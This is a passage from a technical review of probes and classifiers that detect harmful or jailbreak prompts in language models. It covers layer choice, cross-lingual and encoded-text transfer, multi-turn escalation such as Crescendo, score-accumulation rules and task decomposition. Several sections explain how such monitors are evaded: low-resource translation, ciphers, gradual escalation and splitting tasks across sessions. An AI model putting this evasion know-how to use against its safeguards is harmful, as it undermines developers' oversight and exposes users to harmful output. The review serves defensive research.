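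It is still unclear why a suffix helps. David and Fomin offer a partial explanation based on the direction that separates malicious from benign activations. On Gemma, the directions for different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without a suffix and 0.90 with the classification suffixes. With the suffixes, a direction computed without one dataset separated that dataset's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74.

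This doesn't fit all of their results. The same alignment test already gave 0.93 on Llama without any suffix, which should have left little to gain, but Llama's average improvement was the largest of the three. On Gemma, even the unrelated fact produced the alignment, but it improved detection by only 1.29 points. David and Fomin also can't tell whether a request to classify makes every property of the input easier to detect or only activates what the model learned in safety training. To test this, they propose applying the same suffixes to a target unrelated to safety.

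### Which layer to use

Beyond the early layers, layer choice often appears to matter little in tests on data like the training data. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a probe's accuracy on held-out prompts from the training collection rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In *D²-Monitor* (2026), the F1 score varied by only about half a point across four mid-to-late layers of a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token.

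*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Most layers performed about equally on familiar data, but early and final layers lost much more accuracy than middle ones as the test data became less like the training data. Kale and Vishwanath also found that the earliest layers transferred worst overall when they tested prompt injections in applications absent from training. The middle layer was the best choice on three of their six models. It was 0.04 AUROC below the best layer on two others and 0.08 below on Qwen3.5, whose best layers were early.

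One plausible explanation is that early-layer activations mostly reflect individual words, while late-layer activations are specialised for predicting the next token. Some evidence supports the claim about early layers. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful instructions to robots and used a search to pick the layer. For the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT, the search chose layer 0 in four of five training runs, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. Layer 0 holds only the token embeddings, which represent word fragments without any context, so the search, which used familiar data, had selected a probe that detects vocabulary. The early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a similar weakness, as it separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones.

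Middle layers can also fail. Fomin's Llama probe failed almost completely at layer 19 of 32 on one left-out dataset and did far better at the last layer. The best layer can also depend on the feature. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is, computed at each layer. Trends in entropy worked best at roughly 50% to 85% of the model's depth, but average entropy was most useful at the final layer. On a Gemma model, the AUROC of one trend feature fell from 0.796 in that middle-to-late range to 0.458 at the final layer.

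*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested how much the choice of layer depends on the data used to select it. It ranked layers once with carefully paired safe and unsafe prompts, and again with 100 random prompts each from Alpaca and AdvBench. Both times, the top layers were between 14 and 20. This suggests that the selection procedure is fairly robust to the choice of data, but it doesn't show that these layers are best for an unseen attack family.

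Combining layers avoids having to pick one. *ForeSight* (2026), which predicts early on whether an exchange will turn out harmful, averaged an F1 score of 73.1 on Llama-3.1-8B with signals from several layers, compared with 59.9 for the best single-layer probe. It also selects a small subset of the activation values, so combining layers may not account for the whole gain.

Layer, pooling and suffix also interact. Without a suffix, David and Fomin's MultiMax probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.908 at layer 47 and 0.956 at layer 40. Adding the best suffix at layer 47 raised it to 0.955, about as much as moving to layer 40 did. For the single-token probe, the suffix added about three points at either layer. David and Fomin's prompts were all single messages, and Kramár and colleagues used only one layer for their long prompts, so neither study shows which combination would work best on a harmful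 request buried in a million tokens.

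## Other languages and encoded text

A probe trained on English prompts could also work on Swahili ones if the model's internal representation of a prompt's meaning is roughly the same in both languages. This matters because translation is one of the easiest ways to disguise a request, and developers do most safety training in English.

There is some direct evidence for it. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested whether sentences and their translations produce similar activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two perpendicular ones, and computed a score for each layer:

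U-Score = (average similarity between an English sentence and its translation) − (average similarity between an English sentence and the translation of a different sentence)

On Llama 3.3 70B, the U-Score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. A harmfulness classifier at that layer had an average accuracy of 73.4% on four toxicity datasets, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. But even if whole sentences have similar activations across languages, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may not carry over.

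### Four ways that transfer can fail

The table lists four possible problems and how each would affect a probe trained on English and a probe trained on the language in question.

| Problem | English-trained probe | Probe trained on that language |
|---|---|---|
| The model barely understands the language | Ranks prompts poorly | Ranks prompts poorly |
| Harm lies along a different direction in that language | Ranks prompts poorly | Ranks prompts well |
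| All the scores shift | Ranks prompts well, but the English threshold no longer works | Ranks prompts well |
| Recognising the harm takes local knowledge | May do well on translated prompts and badly on local ones | Depends on whether its training data include local prompts |

Weak comprehension is easy to find in small models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, gave Qwen2.5 a prompt in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and the model replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, asked a model a question in Kannada about phishing, and it replied with a remark about the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka.

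A model can give harmful help in a language it understands poorly. Shukla and colleagues translated 280 harmful prompts into five Indian languages, had bilingual reviewers correct the translations, and tested three models. The average share of harmful replies rose from 4.7% in English to 21.1% in Kannada and 22.0% in Gujarati, while refusals fell from 39.3% to about 22%. The researchers interpret the remaining replies, which were neither refusals nor harmful, as a sign of weak comprehension in the Indian languages. But these replies made up 56% of the total in both English and Gujarati, so the off-topic replies themselves are better evidence of weak comprehension than the size of this share.

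### Evidence that the harm signal survives

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked why models refuse less often in some languages. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, into high-resource (more than 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) and low-resource (less than 0.1%) tiers. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

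The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. On average, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The lower refusal rates could mean that the models failed to recognise the harm, or that they recognised it but did not refuse.

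Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, much as Zhao and colleagues did. They then scored each prompt by how far its activation lies along this direction. On test prompts, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in the worst ones. Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages often failed there. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples per class often helped.

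Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier from ten such directions and gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Qwen refused only 4.4% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but the classifier flagged 83.6% of them. Across all six low-resource languages, the classifier flagged 84.5% of harmful prompts on Qwen, 90.6% on Gemma and 67.9% on Llama.

The evidence for Llama is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The classifier's average F1 score in low-resource languages was 0.72 on Llama, compared with 0.82 on Qwen and 0.90 on Gemma. The test set for each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.70. The classifier also transferred much worse between low-resource languages on Llama than on Gemma. On Llama, its average F1 score was 0.80 when it was trained and tested on the same language, but 0.63 when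 it was tested on a different one. On Gemma, the average was 0.91 in both cases.

Aziz and colleagues make a narrower claim in the text than in the title. They conclude that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and they accept that some languages may need better representations. They also found that shifted scores were only part of the problem. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the system added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to trigger a refusal. The classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, so a better threshold would not have helped with those.

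### The same test with harder benign prompts

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the earlier result depends on the choice of benign prompts. Alpaca instructions are so different from AdvBench requests that a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Balani and Panda therefore compared two test conditions, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy condition used AdvBench and Alpaca, while the hard condition used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. A classifier that used only prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

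The probe was a logistic regression trained on activations at the last token of English prompts, using the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC in English. It was then applied unchanged to translations into nine languages. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
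|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
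| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the mean drop from easy to hard was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource languages. The pattern on Aya was almost the same, with a drop of 0.251 in low-resource languages. In Amharic, the hard-condition result on Qwen was not clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.496 to 0.601).

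Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results do show that a high AUROC against easy benign prompts is poor evidence that a probe works in a language. The claim about the representation is less secure, because several other things differ between the two conditions or could produce the same drop:

- The harmful prompts changed along with the benign ones, from AdvBench commands to XSTest questions. Testing AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts, and XSTest's unsafe prompts against Alpaca, would show which change caused the drop.
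- The layer changed too, from 13 to 23 on Qwen and from 3 to 20 on Aya. Activations at a late layer may be more specific to one language. This is less of a concern for Aya, since layer 20 of 32 is not especially late.
- The probe used the last token after the chat software had added its own tokens to the prompt. At that position, Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly follow the model's decision to refuse. If the probe learned to detect refusal, it would get worse in the languages where models refuse least.
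- There was no probe trained on the target languages. Without one, weak comprehension and a language-specific direction look the same.

The near-perfect results in high-resource languages may also be inflated. Balani and Panda trained the final probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. With only 450 examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can memorise its training data, and it would then give the memorised answer to a French translation whose activation is close to that of the English original. The French score of 0.993 therefore doesn't measure how well the probe would do on new French prompts. The English score has a related problem because it comes from random folds, which leave XSTest prompts of the same type in both the training and test sets. Tsatsos tested his probes on XSTest types absent from training, and they scored clearly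 lower.

The two studies are compatible, because a direction can separate a translated bomb request from a translated recipe and still fail to separate it from a harmless question about a bomb in a film. Such a direction helps a developer catch blatant misuse in languages where the model seldom refuses, but it also raises many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Aziz and colleagues used separate training and test prompts, which makes their evidence on blatant requests more reliable than the easy condition in the later study. Neither study reports a detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, and neither used translated jailbreaks, only translated harmful requests.

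### Translation quality and tokenization

A drop in detector performance on a low-resource language could also come from bad translations. Both studies checked this by translating the prompts back into English. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate and scored how similar the results were in meaning to the originals, getting 88 to 98 out of 100. Balani and Panda used a small translation model with 600 million parameters and compared the texts using chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share.

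Differences in translation quality, measured by chrF, explain little of the drop in AUROC. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, the correlation between resource tier and the size of the drop was about 0.7 on both models after controlling for chrF.

Back-translation is an especially weak check for XSTest, because many of its safe prompts depend on a double meaning. A translation model might render "kill a Python process" with a word that only means killing a living thing. The translated prompt would then be nonsense or a question about an actual killing, but it could translate back into English as an exact copy of the original. It would keep its "safe" label, and a probe that flagged it would arguably be right. A native speaker would notice such errors. Shukla and colleagues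 employed reviewers to do this kind of check, but only on harmful prompts, and they did not test any probes.

Tokenization is another possible cause. Tokenizers split text in some languages into many more pieces, which may spread the meaning of a word over several activations. On Qwen, Mandarin needed about 1.1 tokens per English word and Telugu about 8.2. The correlation between this ratio and the AUROC drop was 0.59 on Qwen, which could be due to chance, and 0.72 on Aya. After Balani and Panda controlled for chrF and tokenization, the effect of resource tier was no longer statistically significant. But Hindi doesn't fit the tokenization explanation. It needed 5.3 tokens per English word on Qwen, slightly more than Amharic, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate causes that are so closely related.

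### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

Prompts translated from English describe harm as English speakers do. Oppong and colleagues tested whether local phrasing changes the internal signal. They machine-translated a set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each question in the idioms and style of their community, so each had a literal and a cultural version.

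To measure how much of the English signal carries over, they subtracted the average activation of safe texts from that of harmful ones, separately for English and for each other language. Call the two differences r_en and r_t. The retained component is the share of r_en that r_t recovers:

retained component = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For literal Swahili prompts on Llama, the retained component was 4.73 / 17.32, or 27.3%. In the other 11 combinations of language and model, it was below 10% and often negative.

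Oppong and colleagues see this as evidence against a universal representation of harm, but much of the effect could come from the data. In the African languages, the safe texts came from general collections unrelated to the harmful questions. For Twi, the source was a set of parallel English and Twi sentences. The difference r_t therefore mixes harm with topic and format. Aziz and colleagues used a design better suited to this question, translating the same harmless instructions into every language. They found that a shared direction still separated the harmful and harmless classes in Amharic and Swahili on two of the same models.

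The comparison between literal and cultural prompts is more informative, since both versions share the same safe texts. Adaptation changed the retained component by at most 3.2 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. In Hausa, the literal prompts had a stronger signal on all three models, while in Amharic the cultural version was slightly stronger on Qwen. Some adaptations were very light, though. One Swahili pair differed only in using a colloquial word for "fake" instead of the standard one. The models also understood most of these languages so poorly that there may have been little signal for the adaptation to weaken.

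Aziz and colleagues have better evidence on local forms of harm. They tested their classifier on IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and three regional languages that covers topics such as regional separatism and religious sensitivities. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts. The classifier missed about 5% of the harmful prompts overall and between 2.4% and 3.3% of the region-specific ones. In a test with a single calibration example per class, however, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts allowed through) was 0.89 on Qwen, 0.90 on Gemma and 0.71 on Llama. Accuracy was lowest on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, which involve fewer obviously dangerous words. The harmless prompts were again Alpaca instructions, so the test did not include harmless local requests that sound dangerous to an outsider.

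### Encoded text

What a probe can detect in an encoded request depends on whether the model can recover the content.

If the model can't decode the text, its activations represent only meaningless fragments, and a probe has no harm to detect. But the model can't answer the request either, so a missed detection does no damage.

If the model can decode the text while reading it, the meaning must appear at some layer and some token. The earliest layers probably don't contain it, since they mostly represent individual fragments. It may also appear only at the end of each encoded word, once the model has seen all the pieces. Suppose a 20-word request becomes 120 tokens, and a probe scores +5 on the last token of each word and −1 on the other 100. The mean score is (100 − 100) / 120 = 0, although the same request in plain English might score 5. Taking the maximum instead of the mean would still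 give 5. The pooling rule could therefore matter as much for a short encoded request as it does for a long document.

In a third case, the model decodes the text only by writing it out in its reply or its reasoning. A probe that stops at the end of the prompt would miss the request, but one that also scores the generated tokens could detect it once the model has written it in plain words.

In the broadest test of a defense, Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English training prompts into 52 other natural languages and 20 artificial ones, such as ciphers, and trained their classifier on half of the resulting 73 languages. Its average accuracy was 86.2% in natural languages and 73.1% in artificial ones. On translated benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% across all languages and 81.9% across those not used in training. Most of these benchmarks appear to contain only harmful prompts, so they can't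 measure false alarms. On the two that include benign text, accuracy in unseen languages was only 71% to 73%.

The classifier generally did better in languages that the model understood better. Verma and colleagues measured this understanding by asking the model to classify the sentiment of translated reviews. But the classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts was sometimes fairly high even where the model's sentiment accuracy was close to chance. One possible reason is that a fixed cipher always turns a given dangerous word into the same string, so a classifier trained on that cipher could learn the string without the model decoding it. This would not help with a new cipher.

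In a smaller experiment, Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on English alone and tested it on prompts embedded in Python code. Its accuracy was close to 50% at first, which is chance level for a balanced test, and rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples of the new format. The activations must therefore have contained something that separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but it may not have been harmfulness. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the benign ones from a collection of online comments, and these sources differ in many other ways.

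*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on encoded text until the model had learned to decode it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes built on plain text and used unchanged reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on encoded text the model could decode. These results support the shared-meaning hypothesis for models that decode well. They are less informative about models that recover only part of a message, where the probe may get a weak signal while the model still gives a partly useful answer. He and colleagues' probes score every token of an exchange, including the reply, so the high AUROC doesn't show whether the signal was already present at the end of the prompt.

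## Conversations that escalate over several turns

In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads a request over several messages, building each question on the model's last reply, whereas a translated or encoded request is complete in one message. Someone who wants instructions for an improvised weapon might ask about the history of a war, then about shortages among its soldiers, then about what they used instead, and finally for more detail on one item in the reply. Each message could come from a history student. The last may be only a few words long and name nothing dangerous, because it refers to an item the model has already named.

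The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024. In automated versions, a second language model writes the attacker's messages. If the target model refuses, the program deletes that exchange and tries another wording, so the finished conversation may contain no refusals.

A probe trained on single prompts can fail on such a conversation for three reasons:

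- The last message is mild, so a detector that processes only that message has nothing harmful to find.
- The representation has drifted. The model has processed the whole conversation, but the earlier turns make its activations on the harmful part resemble those of benign text.
- The rule for combining scores is unsuitable. Averaging over turns dilutes a few suspicious ones, while adding them up can push a long harmless conversation over the threshold.

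Adding context helps a detector when the last message is mild, but it can make drift worse. A probe also can't avoid context as easily as a text classifier can, because the last token's activation depends on all the earlier turns unless the developer runs the model on the last message separately.

### The same reply with more turns before it

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, measured how earlier turns affect a probe, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are a fine-tuning method that changes the model's activations on harmful content so that the model can't continue generating it. According to the method's developers, they cut the success rate of unseen single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. They helped much less against Crescendo.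 Automated attacks with ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the hardened one. On the hardened model, the rate for individual goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%.

The researchers used a language model to label whether these attacks had succeeded, but its labels didn't always match their definition of success. So for the detailed analysis, they carried out five successful attacks on the hardened model by hand. The same conversations also work on the original model.

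They then trained a small neural network with two hidden layers as a probe for each model. The training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign exchanges, each with one prompt and one reply. Each token of a reply was a separate example. The activations came from the last layer of the original model and from layer 20 of the hardened one, where the fine-tuning had acted. On the 20% of examples kept for testing, the probes' accuracies were 0.997 and 0.999.

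Those accuracies are probably too high. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets. The hardened model's fine-tuning had also pushed the activations of these two datasets apart, so a probe would almost certainly separate them.

The main test kept the final harmful reply of each attack fixed and varied what the model processed before it. It measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classed as harmful. Because the reply was the same, any change in this share must come from the context. The study plots the shares but doesn't give the numbers, so the table shows only the direction of each effect.

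| Text before the final reply | Share of the reply's tokens flagged |
|---|---|
| Only the attacker's last message | Usually higher than with more turns |
| The last two turns | Usually a sharp drop |
| The full conversation | Low |
| The full conversation, pasted into one user message | Almost the same as the full conversation |
| The full conversation, with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some attacks, little changed in others |
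| The harmful goal, stated outright | Much higher in every attack |

The sharp drop occurred in every conversation except one about firearms, a topic that may have been unlike the harmful training data. Pasting the conversation into one message still jailbroke the model in four of the five attacks, so Crescendo does not need the dialogue format to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model complies because no prompt along the way is explicitly harmful, so its activations stay in a benign region.

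The last row is the most worrying for a monitoring system. The probes classified the reply as harmful when it followed a blunt request, but mostly didn't when it followed the actual conversation. Scoring the model's replies as well as the prompts therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

The evidence covers only five attacks, all from one technique, on one model and its hardened version. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have responded to some difference between the training data and Crescendo other than harm. That difference could be length, because the probes trained only on single exchanges and flagged a smaller share of tokens in long contexts than in short ones. The experiment has no control in which unrelated small talk precedes a plainly harmful exchange. If the share fell there too, the cause would be the longer input rather than the escalation.

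A study from Google DeepMind makes it more likely that conversations change representations in ways that length can't explain. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the answer token to distinguish factually correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. They replayed prepared conversations, such as one about whether the model is conscious, and asked further questions at each turn. For each question, they subtracted the regression's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one.

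Right answers to general science questions kept the higher scores throughout, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, wrong answers came to score as more factual than right ones. Both kinds of question followed the same conversation, so its length alone can't explain the reversal. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers and persisted in later ones, so using a different layer would not have avoided it. A science-fiction story clearly marked as fiction had a much weaker effect.

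Lampinen and colleagues did not test probes for harm, but their result suggests that a common-sense check of such probes could mislead developers. A developer might insert standard harmful prompts late in a long conversation, and the probe could detect them yet fail on the topic the attacker has been discussing.

### Combining the scores of several turns

Suppose a probe gives the five turns of an attack the scores −2, −1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the system flags any score above 1. No turn crosses the threshold. A running sum that resets at zero can collect the weak evidence:

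S[t] = max(0, S[t−1] + z[t]), with S[0] = 0

Here z[t] is the score of turn t. The sum stays at 0 for two turns, then rises to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.7, so the system flags the conversation at the fifth turn. Without the reset, the five scores would add up to −1.3, and an attacker could offset the scores of harmful turns by asking harmless questions first.

Suppose a student takes an eight-turn lesson on computer security, and the detector scores each turn 0.3. The running sum rises from 0.9 to 1.2 at the fourth turn, which raises a false alarm. The table compares the rules on both conversations.

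| Rule | Attack | Security lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Highest turn | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Whole conversation, averaged (turns of equal length) | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Running sum, reset at zero | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Running sum with 0.3 subtracted each turn | 0.9 | 0 |

Averaging and the simple running sum both rank the lesson above the attack, so any threshold that flags the attack also flags the lesson. The last turn's score and the highest turn's score both rank the two correctly, but catching the attack would require a threshold below 0.9, which a single alarming question could exceed. The last turn's score also fails if the attacker adds a harmless message at the end.

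Subtracting a baseline works best here, provided the baseline suits the conversation. With a threshold of 0.5, this rule flags the attack but not the lesson. But a more technical lesson that scores 0.5 per turn would add 0.2 to the total each turn and trigger a false alarm at the third.

Statisticians call this rule CUSUM (cumulative sum) and have used it since the 1950s to detect changes in a series of measurements. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a scoring formula for multi-turn attacks, compares CUSUM with similar methods from other fields and concludes that evidence should be added up, not averaged. That advice assumes that each turn adds new evidence. A probe on the activations of a whole conversation violates this assumption, because an alarming question in the first turn can raise the score of every later turn, and the sum then counts the same question repeatedly.

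### Single turns against longer windows

Tests on real conversations don't clearly favour accumulation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) studied GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. GradSafe adds a short agreeing reply to a prompt and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would need to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how similar this gradient is to the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

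The test set has 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 WildChat conversations with a matching distribution of lengths. The detector scored each group of consecutive user messages, without the model's replies, and kept the highest score. Group sizes ranged from one message to all the user messages in the conversation. The researchers also ran Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B, which produced 149 successful attacks. The table shows the AUROCs.

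| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, scoring each message separately worked best against the human-written attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 50.8% of them, while scoring the whole conversation at once detected 32.0%. The gap was larger in conversations with seven or more user messages, where the AUROC was 0.862 for separate scoring and 0.741 for whole-conversation scoring. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by harmless messages. On Qwen the order reversed, although all the scores were close to chance.

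Crescendo attacks evaded every version of the detector. When it scored three messages together, successful attacks ranked well below ordinary chats because the attacker's messages were polite and formal, while real users' messages were often emotional or provocative. The harmful content was mostly in the replies, which the detector never processed. A probe on activations would have access to those replies, so this result may not apply to it.

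The result also depended heavily on the choice of benign conversations. On the human-written attacks, the three-message version reached an AUROC of 0.984 against 183 conversations that a Gemini model wrote on topics such as cooking and travel, but 0.761 against WildChat. Sheta and colleagues kept WildChat conversations that contain jailbreak templates or other adversarial text because real traffic contains them, which probably lowers the second figure somewhat. But a threshold tuned on the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the WildChat ones, far more than a few jailbreaks could explain.

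### Accumulating evidence from activations

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply the running sum to activations. After each user message, and before the model replies, their system takes an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. It reduces the activation to 69 numbers, five of which measure position along directions related to refusal, and a small network turns these into a risk score r between 0 and 1. The running sum uses the log-odds of the score, ln(r / (1 − r)), which for a logistic regression probe is simply z:

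G[t] = max(0, G[t−1] + ln(r[t] / (1 − r[t])) − κ)

The baseline κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If G is just below the threshold, a second network predicts the activation features over the next three turns, eight times with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight times with benign ones. If the simulated attacks increase G much more than the benign messages do, the system raises the alarm early.

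Yan and colleagues measured how early an alarm comes by counting the turns between the alarm and the first reply that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful. They tested the system on XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 synthetic multi-turn jailbreaks, removing one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average warning, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
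| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| No running sum | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| No simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulated attacks only, no benign futures | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

Removing the running sum raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised the detection rate and gave an earlier warning. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the running sum separates the two kinds of conversation better, because a stricter threshold on single turns might have achieved the same trade-off. A fair test would compare detection rates at equal false-alarm rates.

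The benign conversations are also easier to classify than real ones. GPT-4o wrote each one on the same topic as an attack, so the system can't rely on topic. But Yan and colleagues regenerated any conversation in which one of their three classifiers flagged a turn, which removed the borderline cases that would raise a running sum. A system that raises false alarms on 7.9% of these conversations could raise considerably more on real traffic. The cross-validation also drew training and test attacks from the same collections, so the results don't measure transfer to an unseen family of attacks.

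*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) uses a related method to protect private information held by an AI agent. It tracks "activation velocity", the cumulative movement of the activations towards a privacy violation from turn to turn, to catch an attacker who steers the agent gradually, even if each message looks benign. Whether a request counts as a violation depends on who is asking, since an insurance agent may legitimately receive details that another person may not. Das and Fioretto found that the directions for privacy violations differ between contexts, so a probe trained for one setting may need retraining for another.

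### Conversations as paths and sequences of text

Other detectors follow the conversation over time without access to the model's activations. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represents each message as a vector computed from its text, using either word frequencies or a separate embedding model. In order, these vectors form a path, and a classifier uses features of the path such as its total length, the distance between its ends and the timing of unusual jumps.

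One study ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, of which 69.6% succeeded, and trained a classifier to distinguish successful from failed attacks. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly by measuring conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs made no difference, because the length of the path carried the same information.

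Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that were long enough, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, so the path contains a weak early signal. The experiment includes no benign conversations, so it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary users and doesn't show that the shape of a path can distinguish an attack from a lesson. The length problem also applies to activation probes. If the attacks in a training set tend to be longer or shorter than the benign chats, any detector that can infer length may use it as a surface cue.

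The strongest reported results come from a text-only detector built at the security company Zscaler and described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026). A small language model converts each turn into a summary vector. A second network then uses attention to compare the summaries with one another and to look up individual words in any turn. It can therefore relate a late question to an early one without processing the whole conversation as a single long text.

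The detector's training set had 98,626 conversations, and its test set had 14,038 others. The safe conversations include hard negatives that become more complex or change topic, as attacks do. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model used as a classifier, caught 78.3% with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%.

Replacing the second network with an average over the turn summaries lowered the detection rate to 75.6% and raised the false-alarm rate to 4.6%. Both versions used the same type of model to produce the turn summaries, so this is good evidence that how a detector combines turns matters. A learned combination can use the order of the turns, unlike an average or a maximum.

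Most of the attack strategies in the test set also occur in the training set, including 4,986 conversations that escalate gradually over 6 to 34 turns. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing message with the training data, which prevents simple copying, but the 92.1% score mainly measures performance on familiar attack families. The network could in principle take activations instead of text summaries as input, though it would still need multi-turn attacks to train on.

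## Harmful tasks split into innocuous pieces

One model processes every turn of an escalating conversation. In a decomposition attack, however, the attacker can request each piece of a harmful task separately and combine the answers elsewhere, so a monitored model may never process the whole task. A probe's ability to detect the attack depends on which pieces the model processes together.

| Where the attacker puts the pieces | What one set of activations can reflect | Example |
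|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with instructions for reassembling them | The whole task | DrAttack, a jailbreak from 2024 |
| Successive messages in one conversation | The whole task, by the last message | An AI agent that carries out seven requests in a row |
| Separate sessions, accounts or models | One piece | A cyber-espionage campaign that gave an AI agent many small jobs |

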